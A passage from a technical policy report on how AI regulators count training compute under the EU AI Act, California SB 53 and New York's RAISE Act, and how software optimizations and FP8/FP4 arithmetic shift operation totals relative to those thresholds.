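For recomputation alone, this objection is fairly weak. Recomputing everything once adds a third to the total, close to the 30% error the Commission already accepts. It is also hard to disguise other work as recomputation when a regulator can ask for the model's design. The standard formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves out recomputation, so a developer counting from the design follows the Forum's rule by default. A developer that measures operations on its chips follows Casper and colleagues' rule unless it subtracts the recomputed operations.

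Their case is much stronger for distillation, where an exclusion can remove the training of an entire model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as partly distilled from the company's stronger R1 model. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute used to train R1. The Commission moved away from their position on this between its draft and final guidelines.

Casper and colleagues also propose an itemized report that outsiders could audit. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, justify any estimate or exemption and show the calculation. If recomputation were listed separately, a regulator could include or exclude it without relying on the developer's choice of method. The Commission asks only for a total and a description of the approach, although it also expects developers to keep a record of their assumptions.

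Casper and colleagues would exclude from the count any activity whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. The Commission exempts evaluation and red-teaming, but it counts any compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters, which includes refusal training.

### The American thresholds

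The federal rules that set the pattern for American thresholds are no longer in force. Executive Order 14110 set its limit at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department drafted in 2024 gave more careful instructions for measuring clusters, covering sparsity and multiplications followed by additions, but it never took effect. The 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, since rescinded, was also meant to control exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Casper et al.).

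California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) became law in 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), its threshold is 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't explain how to treat different number formats, utilization or recomputation, which leaves much to the officials who apply it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices during implementation will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

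New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main definition in the text Hochul first signed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The text defined that cost using average published U.S. cloud computing prices at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer.

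That test had the same weakness as California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, because a developer had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations in FP16 costs more than $100 million only if utilization stays below about 51%. A developer whose software achieved higher utilization could have trained the same model without being covered by the law. Fixing the hourly price at the start of training wouldn't have helped, because efficiency changes the number of chip-hours needed, not the price of each hour.

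The amended law has no cost trigger. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Because the definition depends on the developer's own use, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model doesn't appear to become a frontier developer.

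A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and help pay for the state office that administers the law.

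This arrangement softens the access effect. When better software lets a smaller company afford 10^26 operations, the company comes into scope but faces only the lighter duties. A software update can also change chip-hours much more easily than revenue. But a small company's model trained with 10^26 operations may be as capable as a large company's, and New York will ask for less evidence that it is safe.

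New York's definition includes integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by training with whole numbers. But the statute doesn't specify whether an operation on four-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, or whether recomputed operations count. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations takes 1.07 × 10^26 if the developer recomputes the forward pass once. Read literally, "trained using" more than 10^26 operations covers that model, but the Forum's rules do not.

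### Who can change the number

The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules and the Forum's recommendations. "Open" means that the text gives no instruction.

| Rules | Operations counted | Number format | Utilization | Recomputation | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Commission guidelines | More than 10^25, floating-point | All formats count equally | Included in the hardware formula | Excluded | The Commission, by delegated act |
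| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 | Open | Open | Open | The legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26, integer or floating-point | Open | Open | Open | The legislature |
| Frontier Model Forum | No threshold | All formats count equally | Absent from the hardware method | Excluded | Not applicable |

New York's office can adopt rules to implement the law, which could include a method for counting operations, but it can't change the 10^26 figure in the statute. From 2028 it will publish a yearly report that may recommend that the legislature make changes. California's Department of Technology similarly reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to legislators. In both states, changing the number requires a new law.

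The Commission can change the thresholds itself through a delegated act, which lets it amend non-essential parts of a law using a power that legislators have given it. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act. Article 51(3) is worded as a duty, under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission's guidelines describe the same provision as a power. The difference matters because nobody has defined "necessary", and the Commission itself judges when that condition is met.

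LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, with work on the systemic-risk criteria further down. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the July consolidation shows that no update had taken effect. The delay now matters more to developers near the threshold because the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

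The Commission can also change which models the threshold captures by changing how developers count operations. It can review, amend or withdraw its guidelines when experience or technology calls for it, without a delegated act. Whether it has already done so is slightly unclear. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. The later dates are probably errors, since the criterion of 10^23 operations that Mayer Brown describes matches the 2025 text.

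If the Commission reversed its position on recomputation, some models now counted below 10^25 operations would cross the threshold without any further training. Counting teacher models again could also put models over the threshold when their own training uses far fewer operations. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer could keep using its old method after a change. But it would risk a fine, since the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

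## Controlled tests of software gains on fixed hardware

Counting rules determine which operations a developer has to report, but software affects how many operations the developer's chips can perform in ninety days. Engineers measure this effect by running the same model on the same chips with old and new code. In these tests, a single improvement has usually made training 10–30% faster. NVIDIA has reported gains of 27–50% from a year or less of software work on one type of chip.

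### Why chips wait for memory

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He, 2022) uses the A100 as an example. Its main memory delivers about 1.5 trillion bytes per second, or about 375 billion four-byte FP32 numbers. In the same second, the chip can perform 19.5 trillion ordinary FP32 operations, or 52 for every number it reads (the usual figure of 312 trillion applies only to 16-bit matrix multiplication). The chip also has to write each result back, so it must do about a hundred operations per number before the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data.

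Horace He, an engineer on PyTorch, a widely used software package for building models, timed a chip as it doubled every number in a list and wrote the list back, varying the number of doublings. The run time barely changed until the chip doubled each number 64 times. With one doubling, the chip performed 0.2 trillion operations per second, about 2% of its maximum for this kind of arithmetic.

Engineers call a step memory-bound if moving data takes most of the time and compute-bound if arithmetic does. Large matrix multiplications are compute-bound because the chip uses each number many times. Most other steps in a language model are memory-bound. In BERT, an early language model, the steps other than matrix multiplication account for only 0.2% of the operations, but Horace He reports that they run 250 to 700 times slower. At those rates, they would take between 33% and 58% of the run time.

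Newer chips make the problem worse because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak arithmetic speed of computer hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while main memory became 100 times faster and the links between chips 30 times faster. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic became about seven times faster and main memory about four times faster between NVIDIA's A100 and its more recent B200. Software that keeps one generation of chips busy will therefore leave more of the next generation idle, which gives engineers new systems gains to pursue.

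### Kernel fusion

A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip. Each kernel reads its inputs from main memory, does its work and writes the result back. Three steps that follow one another in many language models show how this wastes time:

1. Read list *x*, add a constant to each number, and write the result as list *a*.
2. Read *a*, set a random tenth of the numbers to zero (which discourages the model from memorizing its training data), and write list *b*.
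3. Read *b* and an earlier list *y*, add them together, and write list *c*.

That makes four reads and three writes. Kernel fusion combines the three calculations into one kernel, which reads *x* and *y*, does all the calculations while the numbers are on the chip, and writes only *c*. The seven transfers become three. If each list holds a billion FP32 numbers, the traffic falls from 28 to 12 gigabytes, which an A100 can move in 8 milliseconds instead of 19. The chip does the same arithmetic in both cases. The saving is smaller in training, because the chip needs some intermediate results later in the training step and has to write those out anyway.

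*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect of fusing this sequence and two others in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software. Fusion raised the speed of each A100 from 113 to 135 trillion operations per second (19%) for a model with 175 billion parameters, and from 133 to 148 trillion (11%) for one with 530 billion. The larger model probably gained less because its larger matrix multiplications already kept the chips busier.

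Compilers, which translate code into instructions for the chip, now do simple fusions like this automatically, so a developer who already uses a compiler won't get the 19% gain again.

### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

Some calculations are hard to fuse because their intermediate results don't fit on the chip. The most important one is attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in the text. It starts from three tables, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a table has 1,024 rows of 64 numbers, or about 66,000 numbers. The standard method has three steps:

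1. Read Q and K, multiply them, and write S, a table of scores for every pair of tokens.
2. Read S, convert each row into shares that add up to one (an operation called softmax), and write the result as P.
3. Read P and V, multiply them, and write the output, O.

S and P each have about a million entries (1,024 × 1,024). The chip writes and reads each matrix once, and those four transfers make up 94% of the traffic. A fully fused version would need to move only Q, K, V and O, about a seventeenth as many numbers. But a million 16-bit numbers take two megabytes, and each of the A100's 108 processing units has only 192 kilobytes of fast memory. Softmax also makes fusion harder, because it needs the total of a whole row before it can calculate any share.

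FlashAttention, an algorithm that Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, designed for this problem, works through the tables in small tiles that fit in the fast memory. For each row, it keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and corrects the earlier partial results as new tiles arrive. If two parts of a row have largest scores m₁ and m₂ and totals ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, then the total for both is

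ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

where m is the larger of m₁ and m₂. The final result is exact. When the chip later needs S and P again to correct the parameters, it recalculates them from Q and K tile by tile, which is faster than fetching them from main memory.

Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on one A100, using the attention calculation of a medium-sized GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
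|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 gigabytes | 4.4 gigabytes |
| Run time | 41.7 milliseconds | 7.3 milliseconds |

FlashAttention performs 13% more operations than the standard method but runs 5.7 times as fast. The standard method moved almost a trillion bytes per second, well over half of the memory's maximum of 1.5 trillion, but achieved only 1.6 trillion operations per second, compared with about 10 trillion for FlashAttention.

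Faster software can therefore perform more operations, and regulators would get different totals depending on how they measured compute. A counter on the chip would record 13% more operations for the faster software. An estimate from chip-time and peak speed, with no utilization term, would fall by 82%. Under the European Commission's rules, which exclude recomputation, the total wouldn't change.

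Attention is only one part of training, so the gain for a whole model is smaller, and it depends heavily on the software being replaced. On eight A100s, Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 9.5 days with a popular Hugging Face package and 4.7 days with Megatron-LM. FlashAttention was 3.5 times as fast as the first baseline and 1.7 times as fast as the second, and all three versions were equally accurate. Compared with NVIDIA's record-setting code for BERT, FlashAttention reduced training time only from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes.

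They also used the gain to train a better model. They let the small GPT-2 read 4,096 tokens at a time instead of 1,024, which takes more operations because the model compares each token with more others. Training took 3.6 days, less than Megatron-LM needed with 1,024 tokens, and the model made better predictions. This is the performance effect at a small scale, since the same chips produced a stronger model in less time, with a higher operation count.

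FlashAttention has since become a common starting point for other work. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention. It also describes a successor, FlashAttention-2, that divides the work among the chip's processing units more efficiently.

### Recomputing results to save memory

FlashAttention recomputes to save time, but developers more often recompute because they run out of memory. In the first half of each training step, the model makes its predictions and produces intermediate results called activations. The software needs these again in the second half to work out how to correct the parameters. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) looked at four models with 22 billion to one trillion parameters. Even when split across many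 chips, all of them needed more memory on each chip than the 80 gigabytes an A100 has.

The usual remedy is to store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest, which increases the number of operations by a third. Korthikanti and colleagues found that this made training take 30–40% longer.

They looked for activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to rebuild. In bytes, the activations of one layer take up

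s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

where s is the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts the model processes together, h the count of numbers that represent each token, and a the number of attention calculations per layer. The term 5as/h comes from attention. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, s is 2,048, h is 12,288 and a is 96, so the term equals 80. Attention scores therefore take up 80 of every 114 bytes, or 70%, and recomputing only those adds 2.7% to the operations.

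Korthikanti and colleagues combined this selective method with a better way of dividing the remaining activations among chips. Training ran 29–32% faster than with full recomputation. On 2,240 A100s, the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model rose from 42.1% to 54.2%.

The software change removed most of the repeated work without making the chips busier. With full recomputation, the chips performed a third more operations than the model required, so a quarter of their work was repetition. Counting those extra operations, hardware utilization was about 56%. With the selective method, which adds only 1.6% more operations for this model, it was about 55%.

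Under a rule that counts every operation the chips perform, this change lowers a model's total by about 24%. The model that a literal reading of New York's RAISE Act covers only because of recomputation would drop from 1.07 × 10^26 operations to about 8.1 × 10^25 with the selective method. Its developer could take it out of scope by updating the training software.

### Dividing the work among chips

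Developers split large training runs across chips in three main ways, which they usually combine. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of the data and then combine their updates to the model's weights. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication, so they must exchange results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.

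How a developer splits training across chips can matter more than any single code improvement. Narayanan and colleagues compared their combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism with Microsoft's ZeRO-3, which they ran without tensor or pipeline parallelism. At the speeds they measured on 384 A100s, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take 84 days with the combination and 90 with ZeRO-3. On 1,536 A100s, it would take 23 days with the combination and 74 with ZeRO-3, so quadrupling the chips would save only 16 days with ZeRO-3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeRO-3, which they acknowledge might scale better with tensor parallelism added.

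The best arrangement depends on the speed of the links between chips. Chips in the same server can exchange data quickly, so Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers. In their experiments, a poor combination of the two halved training speed.

If a pipeline has p groups of chips and the software splits a batch into m pieces, the idle time at the start and end is (p − 1)/m of the working time. In the earlier assembly-line example, with four groups and twelve pieces, it came to a fifth of the total. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it by giving each group several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block. With v slices per group, the idle time becomes

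(1/v) × (p − 1)/m

Two slices per group would cut the waste in this example from 20% to 11%. This schedule reportedly improved speed by 10% or more.

But the new schedule requires the groups to exchange v times as much data. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that eight chips in one server were each sending identical data to the next server over slow links. They changed the software so that each chip sent an eighth of the data and the receiving server reassembled it over its fast internal links, which raised speed by up to 11%. Without this second change, the new schedule was slower than the old one for large batches. Gains like these depend on one another, so adding the percentages from separate experiments would give the wrong total.

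Recomputation reduced training speed by up to 33% on a model with 145 billion parameters when batches were small. But it freed enough memory for larger batches, which kept the pipeline full, and the best speed with recomputation was up to twice the best speed without it.

### Communicating while calculating

Chips can also save time by exchanging data while they calculate. If a step needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of communication, it takes 120 milliseconds to do one after the other and 100 if they overlap completely. But a chip often can't start calculating until data arrives, or can't send a result until the calculation is finished.

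*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes how ByteDance engineers reduced the time chips spend waiting on communication. They cut large matrix multiplications into small chunks, so that a chip can send the result of one chunk while it works on the next. They also separated sending from receiving in the pipeline, so that a chip waiting for data can still send what it has finished.

They then added their improvements to Megatron-LM one at a time, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 chips:

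| Change added | MFU after the change | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| None (Megatron-LM) | 47.7% | |
| Two parts of each layer run side by side | 52.3% | Model design |
| Each token attends only to nearby tokens | 53.3% | Model design |
| Overlap in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | Software |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | Software |
| Overlap in data parallelism | 59.5% | Software |
| FlashAttention-2 and fused kernels | 61.2% | Software |
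| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | Software |
| A new optimizer and batches three times as large | 65.3% | Training method |

Overall, MFU rose by a factor of 1.37. The steps that changed only the software raised it from 53.3% to 62.3%, a factor of 1.17. The other steps changed the model or how it learns. Jiang and colleagues checked on a 13-billion-parameter model that these changes did not make its predictions worse, but this is weaker evidence of preserved quality than there is for fusion or FlashAttention, which produce the same results as the code they replace.

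MegaScale's full set of changes helped more on larger clusters. MegaScale was 1.21 times as efficient as Megatron-LM on 3,072 chips and 1.34 times as efficient on 12,288 chips (55.2% MFU against 41.2%). Developers with the largest clusters may gain the most from this kind of work. The baseline was a version of Megatron-LM chosen months earlier, so the gap with the newest version may have been smaller.

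### MLPerf results on unchanged chips

Research papers test one technique or system at a time. MLPerf Training, a set of public benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how much faster training gets on the same chips as many small software improvements accumulate. Companies compete to train a given model to a set quality in the shortest time, and NVIDIA has entered repeatedly with the same chips and newer software.

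The table lists its reported gains. The DeepSeek-V3 figures come from NVIDIA's own comparisons of software versions, not from successive MLPerf entries.

| Model | Chips | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various MLPerf models | One server with H100s | Six months to June 2023 | Up to 17% |
| GPT-3 175B | 512 H100s | June 2023 to June 2024 | Up to 27% |
| GPT-3 175B | H100 generation, per chip | June 2023 to November 2024 | 1.3 times |
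| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | H100 generation, same number | June to November 2024 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | Three months to June 2026 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | Six months, reported in 2026 | 1.5 times |

In *Scaling to New Heights*, Dave Salvator of NVIDIA attributes the 27% gain to software. The causes NVIDIA lists include new FP8 kernels, a better division of electrical power within the chip, and CUDA Graphs, which lets a server's main processor launch many operations with one command. Each H100 reached 904 trillion operations per second. This is 91% of its 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high for a training run, but only about 46% of its FP8 peak. A 27% gain puts the previous year's speed at about 712 trillion, or 72% of the 16-bit peak, which is also unlikely in 16-bit training. Both runs therefore probably used FP8, and the gain probably came from better software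 rather than a switch to a shorter number format.

The two overlapping GPT-3 results suggest that progress slowed. Performance was 27% higher after one year and, according to Salvator in *Peak Training*, 1.3 times its original level after about seventeen months. If NVIDIA measured both figures in the same way, the chips gained at most about 6% in the last five months, allowing for rounding. Over the same five months, fine-tuning Llama 2, which MLPerf had just introduced as a test, became 26% faster. Engineers probably find the largest savings soon after they start working on a model.

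DeepSeek-V3 gained more in a shorter time. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that the model's speed on each GB300, a recent data-centre chip, had risen from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months. In a separate post, NVIDIA reported a gain of 1.5 times over six months on the same system. The model is a mixture of experts, so chips must send each token to whichever part of the network will process it. Much of the work went into overlapping this communication with computation so that chips spend less time waiting for data.

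NVIDIA also listed what each improvement contributed:

- Kernel fusion, together with CUDA Graphs that cover a whole training step, gave more than 8%.
- Better overlap of communication and calculation gave another 8%.
- Faster code for routing tokens to the right part of the network gave 5%.
- A more even division of layers along the pipeline gave 4%.

These factors multiply to 1.27, the entire reported gain. But NVIDIA also credits a switch to an 8-bit format in the attention step, without giving a figure, so some of the gains probably overlap. The same fusion and CUDA Graphs work made GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, train 93% faster, so the gain on one model is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

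The largest speedups come from software that was slow to begin with. Over six months, NVIDIA's changes to JAX, Google's package for writing machine-learning programs, made DeepSeek-V3 train nearly ten times as fast on 256 chips. JAX reached 1,025 trillion operations per second per chip, so it must have started at about 100 trillion. Megatron-LM was still well ahead, at 1,648 trillion.

Salvator told VentureBeat that software typically makes a generation of chips two to two and a half times as fast over its lifetime (VentureBeat's *MLPerf 4.0 training results show up to 80% in AI performance gains*). At a gain of 27% a year, speed would double in about three years. This is a vendor's estimate of its own record, but the measured gains make the lower end plausible.

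Gains of this size matter most to developers just below a threshold. At 40% utilization, $10 million buys 7.9 × 10^24 FP16 operations on H100s. If software made the H100s 27% faster, the same money would buy just over 10^25, enough to reach the EU threshold. Much of this software is public, so developers without NVIDIA's engineers can use it too.

### How far the results carry over

These tests are good evidence that software caused the gain, because the chips stayed the same, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary developer will get. NVIDIA's engineers wrote the software, chose the settings and know the chips better than almost anyone else, and the company has a commercial reason to advertise improvements. MLCommons checks the benchmark entries but doesn't vouch for how companies describe them. Its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects entrants'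 own statements, including one in which the cloud company CoreWeave describes its scaling on DeepSeek-V3 as near-linear. CoreWeave's training time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips to 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so four times as many chips did the work 2.7 times as fast.

Training on the same chips can also take less time because it needs less computation, even if the chips work no faster. In the same collection, HPE reports cutting the time to train Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target from 475 minutes to 50 on a single rack of chips. It reduced the number of warm-up steps, in which the software gradually increases the size of its corrections to the model, and processed less data in each step. The model reached the target with less computation, so this is mainly an algorithmic gain. HPE entered the result in MLPerf's open division, which allows such changes. Counting it as a systems gain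 would exaggerate how much faster chips are becoming.

The runs are also very short. The largest MLPerf entries in 2026 finished in two to ten minutes, and the GPT-3 test on 512 H100s took less than an hour (NVIDIA). A real training run can last weeks, during which chips fail, the software saves copies of the model, and small delays build up. Jiang and colleagues found that the MFU of a long run gradually declined even though the arithmetic in each step took the same time. They traced this to irregular pauses, some caused by the software clearing unused data from memory, which made chips drift out of step and wait for one another. The decline would probably not have shown up in a ten-minute benchmark.

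### Why Moore's law comparisons don't isolate software

MLCommons also compares MLPerf results with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In version 5.1, results on two generative AI tests improved faster than Moore's law would predict, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*. This comparison can't show how much software contributed, because the hardware changes between rounds. That round included 65 different systems built on 12 kinds of AI chip, and nearly half of the entries used more than one server. MLCommons credited "new generations of systems" for the improvement. Companies often change the number format at the same time. For example, AMD's gain of 3.5 times on one test came from a newer chip that also used FP4 instead of FP8.

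Even results from a single type of chip can mislead if the number of chips changes. NVIDIA trained the GPT-3 benchmark in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s in June 2023 (NVIDIA) and in 3.4 minutes on 11,616 H100s a year later. The second run was 3.2 times as fast, compared with the 1.4 times that Moore's law implies for one year, but it also used 3.2 times as many chips, so each chip did about the same amount of useful work per minute. On a fixed 512 chips, software made training 27% faster over the year, which is below the Moore's law rate.

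## Lower-precision arithmetic and what it does to the count

A shorter number format raises a chip's top speed, while better software keeps the chip busier. Developers moved from FP32 to the 16-bit formats and then to FP8, and since 2025 some have trained in FP4. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so each move to a shorter format lets the same chips add to a model's compute total faster.

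### Why shorter numbers are faster

Multiplying two long numbers by hand takes one small multiplication for each pair of digits, so numbers with half as many digits take about a quarter of the work. Multiplier circuits scale similarly, so designers can fit many more multipliers for short numbers into the same chip area. Short numbers are also quicker to move. Memory that delivers a billion FP16 numbers in a given time delivers two billion FP8 numbers.

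NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are the company's first to support FP4 training directly. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the chips' peak speed for matrix multiplication is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. In FP4 it is four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the newer GB300.

The four-bit FP4 format on these chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The software therefore divides numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, each block of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

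Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. Dividing the whole block by 0.002 turns it into 6, the largest value available. Another number in the block, 0.0064, becomes 3.2, and the nearest available value is 3. Multiplying 3 by 0.002 gives 0.006, an error of about 6%. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* also uses the rounding of 3.2 to 3 as its example and notes that such errors build up over many layers and training steps.

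### How mixed precision keeps training stable

Developers who train "in FP4" use it only for the large matrix multiplications. Under NVIDIA's method, each training step works roughly like this:

1. The software keeps a main copy of the parameters in FP32 and makes a rounded FP4 copy for the chip to use.
2. The chip multiplies the FP4 copy by FP4 inputs, adds up the products in higher precision and passes on the result in BF16 or FP32.
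3. It works out the corrections to the parameters, called gradients, with two more multiplications of the same kind.
4. The software adds up the gradients in FP32 and applies them to the main copy.

The FP32 copy matters because most individual corrections are smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP4 values. If the software stored only the FP4 version, rounding would erase them. In FP32 they accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded copy.

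NVIDIA also rounds gradients up or down at random. A gradient of 3.2 becomes 4 a fifth of the time and 3 the rest of the time, so the average is still 3.2. Always rounding to the nearest value would push some gradients in the same direction at every step.

Some layers need more precision than FP4 offers. NVIDIA found that training failed to converge when every such layer used FP4, and recommends keeping about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in BF16 or FP8. Later techniques have not removed this requirement. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several methods, but its 8-billion-parameter model still became unstable after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4.

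The exceptions take up much of the run time. Suppose a job takes 100 hours in BF16, and 85% of its operations move to FP4 at four times the speed. Those operations now take 21 hours and the remaining 15% still take 15 hours, for a total of 36 hours. The same job entirely in FP8 would take 50 hours, so the move from FP8 to FP4 makes training 1.4 times as fast, not twice. If the sensitive layers used FP8 instead of BF16, the total would be 29 hours, about 1.7 times as fast as the all-FP8 job.

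### Training in low precision and quantizing a finished model

Quantizing means rounding a model's numbers to a shorter format. Developers often do it after training so that the model takes up less memory and answers faster. This doesn't change training compute, because the training has already happened, and Erben and colleagues leave it out of their definition for that reason. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a BF16 model with its released FP4 version, which has the same training total, on a range of tests. Both scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the FP4 version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a command line.

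Quantization-aware training falls between these two cases. Developers round the parameters during training so that the model learns to work despite the rounding. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) explains that rounding only the parameters does not speed up the training arithmetic. Current chips need both inputs to a matrix multiplication in the same format, so the software converts the rounded parameters back to the longer one. Only low-precision training, which also shortens the activations, makes the arithmetic faster.

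NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes DeepSeek's newest large model as having FP4 built into its architecture. But according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), during the later stages of training the software rounded the parameters to FP4 and then converted them back to FP8 for the calculations. It used FP4 directly only when the model was generating answers for reinforcement learning. An outsider who relied on NVIDIA's description and entered the FP4 peak into the hardware formula could overestimate the compute used in the rest of those later stages by a factor of two or three.

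A model described as "trained in FP4" may not have been trained with FP4 multiplications. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's early FP4 experiments simulated the format by rounding numbers and then multiplying them in BF16. Those runs tested whether a model could learn despite FP4 rounding, but they didn't train any faster. NVIDIA later used real FP4 multiplications to pretrain the two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra.

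### How quickly developers adopt a new format

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 of 837 notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025. A script searched technical reports and published code for relevant passages, and a language model then assigned each model a format. FP16 and BF16 each came into some use in their first two years, reached half of models by about the third year and became the default within five. In May 2025, Epoch AI judged that FP8 was just emerging and could become standard by around 2028, possibly followed later by FP4.

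The script was fairly reliable, making eight errors on the 194 hand-labelled cases Epoch AI used to check it. The larger problem is that two-thirds of the models have no identifiable format, including many of the best-known recent ones. The models that adopted new formats early also tended to be among those with the most training compute, often in the top tenth for their year. Models near a legal threshold have therefore probably changed format sooner than the survey's average.

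Events since then fit a faster timetable than Epoch AI's forecast. DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 in 2024, and NVIDIA used DeepSeek's method as the FP8 baseline for the FP4 experiments it published in September 2025. By then, only four months after the forecast, NVIDIA was calling FP8 training widely adopted, though it is not a neutral judge because it sells the chips that benefit.

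In November 2025, NVIDIA submitted the first FP4 results in the MLPerf Training benchmarks. It used FP4 for every large language model in version 5.1 and switched to FP8 for the last few training steps to recover accuracy. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA reported 42% more performance per Blackwell chip than in the previous round, based on runs with 2,560 and 2,496 chips. The gain comes from other software improvements as well as FP4, and it is still far below the doubling in peak speed. Elsewhere, NVIDIA reports that FP4 pretraining of the same model is 1.9 times as fast as FP8, but it doesn't specify that both runs used the same hardware, so the 42% is the better guide to what existing chips gained.

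Other companies are adopting lower precision at different rates. In the June 2026 round, AMD also submitted FP4 results, but Dell reported using a mixture of BF16 and FP8, and Cisco used FP8 on its NVIDIA systems and FP4 only on its AMD systems.

The largest documented FP4 training runs are NVIDIA's own. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model pretrained in FP4 from start to finish. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger one, a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, which NVIDIA pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut gives

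6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is two-thirds of the EU threshold, before adding the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining on about 30 trillion tokens would have put the model over the threshold. NVIDIA believed this was the largest demonstration of stable FP4 training, so there was probably no published FP4 pretraining run above 10^25 operations by June 2026. Unpublished ones may exist, since leading developers rarely disclose their number formats. NVIDIA names Amazon Web Services, Cohere, Google Cloud, Kimi AI, Microsoft AI and Mistral among the organizations it is working with on FP4 pretraining, though this does not mean they have trained flagship models in the format.

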